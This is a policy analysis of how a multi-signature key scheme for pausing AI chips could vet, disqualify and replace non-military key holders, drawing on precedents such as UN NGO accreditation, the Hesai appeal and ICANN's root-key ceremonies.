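An American judge can read American secrets and rule on them, but the United States and China have no judge whom both would trust to do that. Britain and Canada have a partial solution in some security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who can't see it. This would be less convincing between rivals, because the accusing government would decide which lawyers to clear.

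A better rule would let states use secret intelligence to start an investigation but not to decide it. If the CIA learned that a candidate had a hidden contract with the PLA, it could tell the assessors which bank account or office to examine without explaining how it knew. The assessors could then disqualify the candidate on evidence that every state could see. The IAEA did something similar when it took its own samples at Turquzabad after Israel identified the site.

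This rule would miss some real ties, particularly those known only from an intercepted call or an informant. That is a serious weakness, but if secret evidence were enough on its own, any powerful state could veto a candidate.

### How many tied bodies would pass a check

Even an accurate check lets some bodies with military ties through, and the number depends on how many of them apply. If 10 of 40 candidates have hidden military ties, and the check is right 90 percent of the time about both tied and clean bodies, it will on average pass 1 tied body along with 27 clean ones.

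The check passes 27 of the 30 bodies without military ties and wrongly rejects 3. It catches 9 of the 10 bodies with ties and passes 1. Of the 28 bodies that pass, 1 (3.6 percent) has military ties.

Suppose governments put forward bodies they secretly control, so that 20 of the 40 are tied. The check passes 18 clean bodies and 2 tied ones, so 10 percent of those that pass are tied, nearly triple the earlier share, even though the check is as accurate as before.

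A 90 percent chance of finding a well-hidden tie is also optimistic. The last two rows of the table use 50 percent instead.

| Tied bodies among the 40 | Ties the check finds | Clean bodies that pass | Tied bodies that pass | Tied share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 27 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 27 | 5 | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 18 | 10 | 36% |

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. In the original example, two checks would pass about 24 clean bodies and, on average, 0.1 of a tied one, which cuts the tied share of bodies that pass to 0.4 percent. They would also wrongly reject about 6 clean bodies instead of 3. But if both checks relied on the same public records, they would tend to miss the same ties.

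These percentages also assume that someone picks the key holder at random from the bodies that pass. If governments choose, a government that secretly controls a candidate will lobby for it, and the one body with military ties among the 28 might be the favourite. Drawing lots would remove this advantage.

Governments put forward organisations they back when an official status is worth having. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with consultative status at the United Nations can enter its buildings and speak at the Human Rights Council. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that the number of Chinese NGOs with this status had almost doubled since 2018, to 106. China's foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had guided domestic NGOs to go global at the UN, and local governments ran tutorials on how to apply.

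ICIJ judged 59 of the 106 groups to be closely connected to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Viana David, who also counted 106, thought nearly all of them appeared to be under the state's effective control. The results differ partly because the two used different definitions of a state link. ICIJ did not count a group as state-linked merely because a government department or party body monitored it, since the law requires this of every Chinese NGO. Viana David counted signs such as a party branch written into a group's statutes. A key-holder rule would need to define what counts as a tie before anyone started checking.

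The UN figures suggest that the example with 20 tied candidates is realistic, and a government would gain far more from an AI key than from a speaking slot in Geneva. But the figures don't measure how often a check for military ties would fail, because these were ties to a government and a party, and the UN's rules do not bar all state funding.

### What different checks could detect

| Check | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
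|---|---|---|
| Sworn disclosure | Ties that the body's leaders know about and admit | Lies, and ties hidden from the leaders themselves |
| Audit of funding and staff | Unexplained income, dependence on defence money, staff on another payroll | Informal instructions |
| Register of secondments | Staff on open loan from a government | People who left a service on paper but still report to it |
| Panel of rival states | Covert ties that a rival has discovered | Ties that no member knows about or wants to expose |

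Sworn disclosure is the cheapest of these. NGOs that apply for UN status must submit their charters and latest accounts, and say whether government officials sit on their boards and how much money they take from governments. Yet ICIJ found that 53 of the 106 Chinese groups publicly pledged loyalty to the party on their websites or in official documents. Many of the ties were therefore already public, and more disclosure would not have kept these groups out unless someone acted on it. The main benefit of requiring a sworn statement from a key holder is that a lie could be a reason for removal even if nobody could prove that it had affected a signature.

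Auditors can test whether the statement is true. One precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a Huawei-owned centre in England that examined the company's equipment for use in British networks. Ernst & Young regularly audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the sixth audit had found no major concerns. The seventh produced four observations, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) was satisfied that the centre had remained independent during 2020.

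The audits checked the centre's independence from only one party. They did not check its independence from British intelligence, and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, chaired the oversight board. An AI key holder's auditors would have to look for influence from every large military power, so they should come from several countries.

A register of secondments would show which governments had lent staff to a key holder. The UN already keeps a similar record. The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* asks for a report every two years on people who work for the UN without a UN salary, including their nationality, length of service, department and functions. The UN counted 6,166 such people in its Secretariat in 2022–2023, but that total is a poor guide to government influence because it includes interns as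 well as experts on loan (United Nations, 2025). A key holder's register should also give each person's employer and say whether they have a job to return to. Such a register would have shown how many of UNSCOM's inspectors still worked for governments, but it would not have revealed the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's equipment.

None of these checks would detect informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister. The best available evidence may be a body's past behaviour. ICIJ found that none of the 33 Chinese NGOs on the Human Rights Council's lists of speakers in 2024 criticised China. A candidate that has publicly contradicted its own government on an important issue has at least shown that it can, whereas a new body would have no such record.

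Rival states have the best chance of discovering what a government is hiding, but they also have reasons to reject honest candidates. A committee of 19 states reviews NGOs' applications for UN consultative status, and any member can delay an application by asking a question. According to Viana David, China asked 747 questions between 2020 and 2024, about 18 percent of the total, and some applications have waited more than six years. The UN's human rights office told ICIJ that trying to separate authentic NGOs from others would be unworkable and open to abuse.

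Requiring more objections to reject a candidate protects more clean candidates but lets through more with hidden military ties. Suppose five rival states review each candidate independently. Each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a hidden tie and a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a clean candidate. If one objection is enough, the panel rejects 97 percent of candidates with ties but also 41 percent of clean ones. If two are needed, it rejects 81 percent of candidates with ties and 8 percent of clean ones. If three are needed, it rejects only about 1 percent of clean candidates but misses half of those with ties.

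Requiring objections from two states therefore seems a sensible compromise, provided that each objection comes with evidence the whole panel can examine and that the panel must decide by a deadline. The two states should not be close allies. A US diplomat told ICIJ that China and its allies take turns blocking NGOs for one another, and two objections from such a group would be little stronger than one.

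## Whether the rule can be enforced once keys are issued

A body can pass every check before it receives a key and acquire military ties afterwards. Those ties could be as minor as a research grant. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, if the chips stopped accepting signatures from the only non-military holder, no valid set of three would remain, and every covered machine would stop within about a week. Governments would have to choose between tolerating a compromised holder and shutting down the world's AI industry.

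The chips in *d/acc* need three signatures, but Buterin doesn't say how anyone would change the public keys the chips use to check them. If the keys can't be changed, the chips would keep accepting a holder's signatures even after a treaty panel ruled that the holder no longer counted as non-military. Making the keys changeable would allow disqualification to be enforced, but it would also give whoever changes them power over the whole scheme.

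If a holder were disqualified for refusing to sign, the pause would continue and the machines would stay off until a successor signed. A government that wanted its data centres running again would therefore care most about who chose the successor.

### Keeping the machines on after a disqualification

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a similar problem with rules that governments could update on AI chips. In its basic design, a small group of approvers, probably major states, must all sign any new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a device with no current version locks. To stop a single approver from locking every device by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the old version. That works badly for Buterin's purpose, because if two of three key holders could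 extend an expiring permission, two militaries could keep the machines on over the civilian body's refusal.

A standby holder is a better remedy. Manufacturers could store a second non-military body's public key on each chip and let either body supply the third signature. The machines could then keep running if one body were lost, but a pause would require both to refuse. In the earlier illustration, a non-military body had a 0.15 chance of wrongly signing under pressure, and the chance that both militaries gave in was 0.4. With two independent non-military bodies, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. The chance that the machines wrongly keep running therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.11.

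The standby's key could instead stay inactive until a review panel signed an order that removed the old holder and activated the standby. This keeps the single veto, as long as nobody gains control of the panel. The order has to be explicit because a missing signature doesn't show a chip whether the holder lost its key or decided to start a pause. If the standby took over automatically after two weeks without a signature, a government could end a pause by waiting that long and persuading the standby to sign.

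A grace period would let the machines run on two signatures for, say, eight weeks while governments replaced the third key holder. If any missing signature triggered it, every pause would begin eight weeks late. If only a panel's order triggered it, the other two holders would control compute alone during that time. Both might be military, and they would then have a strong reason to seek the third holder's disqualification just as evidence of danger mounted.

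A larger set of holders with a lower threshold can survive some losses without a standby. Suppose compute needs five signatures from seven holders, four military and three non-military. If a panel disqualifies one non-military holder, six valid keys remain, and the other two non-military holders can still halt compute together. A second disqualification would leave five keys and give every remaining holder a veto, as under 3-of-3. The drawback is that one conscientious body can't start a pause alone while all seven keys are valid. The rule fails if the four militaries give in together and at least one of the three non-military holders joins them, which has a probability of 0.4 × (1 − 0.85³), or about 0.15.

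| Arrangement | Chance that the machines wrongly keep running | After one non-military holder's disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| One non-military holder, no standby | 0.06 | Everything stops within about a week |
| One holder, with a standby that only a panel can activate | 0.06 if the panel is honest | Machines keep running if the standby signs in time |
| Two interchangeable non-military holders | 0.11 | Machines keep running if the other signs |
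| 5-of-7 with three non-military holders | 0.15 | Machines keep running if five others sign |

The standby that only a panel can activate fits Buterin's aims best, because one civilian body can still start a pause.

### Who may change the list of keys

Anyone who can change the list of accepted keys can defeat the non-military clause without breaking any cryptography. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure in which an update needs valid signatures from at least *k* authorised signers and can replace the list of signers or change *k*. If two of the three key holders could approve an update, two militaries could swap the civilian body's key for one of their own and then produce all three signatures every week. Requiring all three to approve would prevent this, but then a disqualified holder could block its own removal.

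A separate, larger group should therefore have the power to change the list. Suppose there are nine approvers, none of them a key holder, and a change needs six signatures. If at most three approvers are military, the militaries cannot change the list by themselves or block a change that the other six want.

A chip can't check whether a new key belongs to a civilian body. Manufacturers could label some keys "non-military" and make the chip require one signature from a labelled key, but people would still decide which keys got the label. Aarne and Petrie consider building limits on future rules into the hardware and find that such limits are hard to state precisely enough for a machine.

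*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that some changes could need more approval than others. A panel might activate a standby already on the list, while adding a new body would need approval from six of the nine approvers. The designers could also make it impossible to abolish the non-military slot, but then nobody could later repair a security flaw in the unchangeable part without the cooperation of the machines' owners.

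Petrie's idea of building public keys into the circuit would go further by leaving no list to change. Manufacturers could still build in four or five standby keys along with the original three. Once the panel had used all the standby keys, replacing another key would require new hardware.

Approvers could also cheat in secret. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which everyone agrees to a stricter rule, but a few approvers quietly extend the old one and keep using it in their own data centres. Enough approvers acting together could likewise load a private list of keys into one army's machines, recreating the exemption Buterin wanted to prevent. He suggests requiring proof that signatures have been published on a blockchain, and chips could be built to reject any list of keys without the same proof. Chips could also report which version they were running, though a government might claim that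 some of its chips had gone missing.

The internet's root key has the same weak point. IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2023), a draft from the internet's main standards body, says that the reason for trusting such a key lies outside the security protocol. ICANN publishes the key, and the operators of other computers choose to accept it. ICANN's *Root Zone Evolution Review Committee (RZERC)* describes a standing committee that advises the organisation's board on major changes to the root. ICANN asked for public comments in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) before changing the type of signature the key produces. An AI scheme could copy this open consultation, but advice would be too weak a check on governments that wanted their computers back, so the outside members would need votes.

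### What the Hesai appeal requires

The appeal by Hesai, a lidar maker, is a useful guide to how a panel should hear a challenge. The US Defense Department listed Hesai as a Chinese military company in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October the Department withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with extra grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the record only after the decision was final.

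In August 2026 Garcia, writing for the appeals court, held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the US government from taking away liberty or property without due process. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically excluded it from certain government contracts and grants. Together, these two harms were enough to trigger the protection, even though Hesai had not named a contract it wanted.

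The Department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence it planned to use, and let the company respond, before making the decision final. Following earlier cases about terrorist organisations, the court treated a chance to respond in writing as the minimum. A general appeal to national security did not excuse the failure, though the Department might have justified a delay by showing specifically that early notice would harm security.

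The Department raised a more specific worry that companies with advance notice could hide their ties by moving assets or concealing their owners. This is a reasonable concern about some companies, but the Department hadn't explained how it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was a target. The court also refused to treat the error as harmless just because Hesai had not shown what it would have said.

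The ruling binds only US authorities, because the Fifth Amendment limits only the US government. Chinese ministries can ignore it, and so could a panel that several states set up by treaty. If the Pentagon put a key holder on its list, an American court might order a hearing, but that would not settle whether the world's chips should accept the holder's signature.

### How an international panel could decide

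An international panel could follow the order in the Hesai ruling, with the evidence first, then the answer, then the decision. It should not adopt the ruling's remedy, which left Hesai's listing in force while the Department repeated the process. By the time of the ruling, 96 weeks had already passed since the October listing. A key holder shut out for that long would miss 96 weekly decisions, nearly as many as there are in a two-year pause.

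A faster procedure might run like this:

1. A state files a challenge, with evidence that the holder is allowed to see.
2. The holder has two weeks to answer in writing.
3. The panel rules within another two weeks and publishes its reasons.
4. If the panel disqualifies the holder, the same order activates the standby.

The holder would keep its key in the meantime and make about four weekly decisions. The panel could suspend the holder at once only on specific evidence of an emergency, such as soldiers occupying its offices. If the panel replaced a holder during a pause, the successor should wait perhaps four weeks before its first signature. Otherwise governments might bring a weak challenge in the hope of getting a more obliging holder. The wait would prolong some mistaken pauses, but removing that temptation seems worth the delay.

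Few existing institutions could do this job. The UN Security Council can act quickly, but any of its five permanent members could veto a disqualification, and all five have large armies. The International Court of Justice is more independent, but usually takes years to decide a case. A new panel with its members already appointed would be better. The Olympic Games offer a precedent for fast rulings, with a special tribunal that normally decides within 24 hours of an application.

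The panel also needs protection from governments that want to stop it from working. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members left to hear new cases. Panel members should therefore stay in office until their successors take over.

### New contracts and staff who move

Disqualifying a holder is too drastic a response to many new military ties. If a holder accepts a small defence contract, the rule could require it to report the contract within 30 days and end it within another 60. The panel would need to act only if the holder refused or had hidden the contract. A holder that came to depend on defence money would be a more serious case, because it might be unable to give the money up.

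Cooling-off periods apply to officers who join the holder, but staff also leave for military jobs. A director who hopes to work for a defence contractor next year has a reason to please the defence ministry now. The holder could ban such moves for several years but would have little power over people who had already left. Paying part of their salary only after the ban ends would help enforce it, but would also make recruitment harder, particularly among security experts, who often work in defence.

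Most rules of this kind don't account for military reservists. A civilian engineer in the reserves can be on active duty a week after receiving a call-up notice. Reservists should either have no access to the key or give up their access cards as soon as they receive a notice. In countries with conscription, this could exclude much of the younger workforce.

Regular requalification, perhaps every two years, would catch changes that nobody had reported. But if approval lapsed automatically, a government could remove a holder without evidence by delaying the vote. Approval should continue unless the panel finds against the holder. Fixed review dates give holders time to hide ties, so the panel should also make some unannounced checks.

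### Seizure and forced signatures

None of these rules would stop a host government from taking over a key holder in wartime. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazis took control of the International Criminal Police Commission, the Vienna-based forerunner of Interpol. They later moved it to Berlin, and Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, became its president. The commission was still international on paper, so anyone who applied the status test to its founding documents could have missed the takeover.

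A forced signature can be harder to notice than a seizure. In March 1939, after German troops occupied Prague, the directors of Czechoslovakia's central bank were forced to order the transfer of about 23 tonnes of its gold to an account of the German central bank. The Bank for International Settlements, which held the gold in London, carried out the order because it was formally valid. An AI chip would also accept a forced signature, because the mathematical check can't show whether the signer had a choice.

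The holder could give its staff a duress code that made the signing device erase the key. This would defeat an attacker who wanted to end a pause, but it would help one who wanted to halt a rival's computers, because every machine would stop until the panel activated the standby. The second attacker might not need to coerce anyone, since switching off the signing device would also stop the machines.

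### Dividing the key among several countries

The holder could protect itself against both kinds of attack by dividing its key among five offices in different countries, so that any three offices could sign together. A single host government could then neither produce nor block the holder's signature. If each office had an independent 0.15 chance of wrongly signing, the chance of at least three doing so would be about 0.03.

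This benefit depends on choosing countries that are unlikely to act together. The IAEA, for example, has its headquarters in Vienna and regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo, but Canada and Japan are close American allies. The agency would need offices in other parts of the world before the division protected much against pressure from the US government.

Dividing the key also makes it less clear who decides. If each office judged the evidence for itself, three of the five would have to refuse before a pause could start. A simpler arrangement would be for one board, with members in several countries, to decide and for the offices to carry out its decision. An office should withhold its share if it suspects that someone has coerced the board.

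The holder can replace an office without changing the public key on any chip. In a common method, the private key is a number *s*, and the holder hides it in a curve with random coefficients *a* and *b*:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Office 1 receives the value f(1), office 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any three values determine the curve and therefore *s*, while two give no information about *s*. To replace an office, the holder adds another random curve, g(x), with g(0) = 0. This changes every office's value but not *s*. The departing office can then use its old value only if it obtains two other old values, so the remaining offices must destroy theirs.

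### How ICANN replaces the root-key volunteers

The internet's root key shows that an organisation can replace the people who guard a key without interrupting its use. IANA lists every volunteer's dates of service, and by its count 17 of the 21 positions have changed hands since 2010. Another 12 people are on standby, and IANA expects them to meet the same requirements as active volunteers and to be able to fill a vacancy immediately.

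A volunteer who resigns must continue until a successor takes over at a ceremony. This arrangement would work for an AI key holder whose new ties were minor, but not for one under military occupation. But when Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the seven recovery cards, died in 2021, his successor's term didn't begin until 2022. The gap was tolerable because any five of the seven holders could restore the key.

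IANA can make volunteers retire after five years, but it can retire at most one of the officers who attend ceremonies this way at each regular ceremony. The ceremonies are three months apart (Davies 2022, *Root Zone DNSSEC Update*), so replacing all 14 officers this way would take three and a half years. A similar limit for an AI key holder would stop a government from quickly filling the key holder's offices with loyal staff.

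Weekly signatures would leave much less room for disruption. Davies reports that ICANN changed its ceremony schedule in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. It could do so because each ceremony produces months of signatures. An AI key holder would have no such reserve, so it would need enough trained staff near its offices to sign every week.

The DNS root key is a weaker precedent for disqualification. IANA can, at its own discretion, dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and its criteria describe no appeal. That may be acceptable for a volunteer who checks a procedure, but a body that could halt the world's AI industry would need an independent hearing on its disqualification.

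Replacing a volunteer also leaves the root key itself unchanged, and changing that key takes much longer. The root began using a new key on 11 October 2026, and IANA plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. A seized AI key could not safely remain valid for three months, which is a good reason to put standby keys on the chips in advance.
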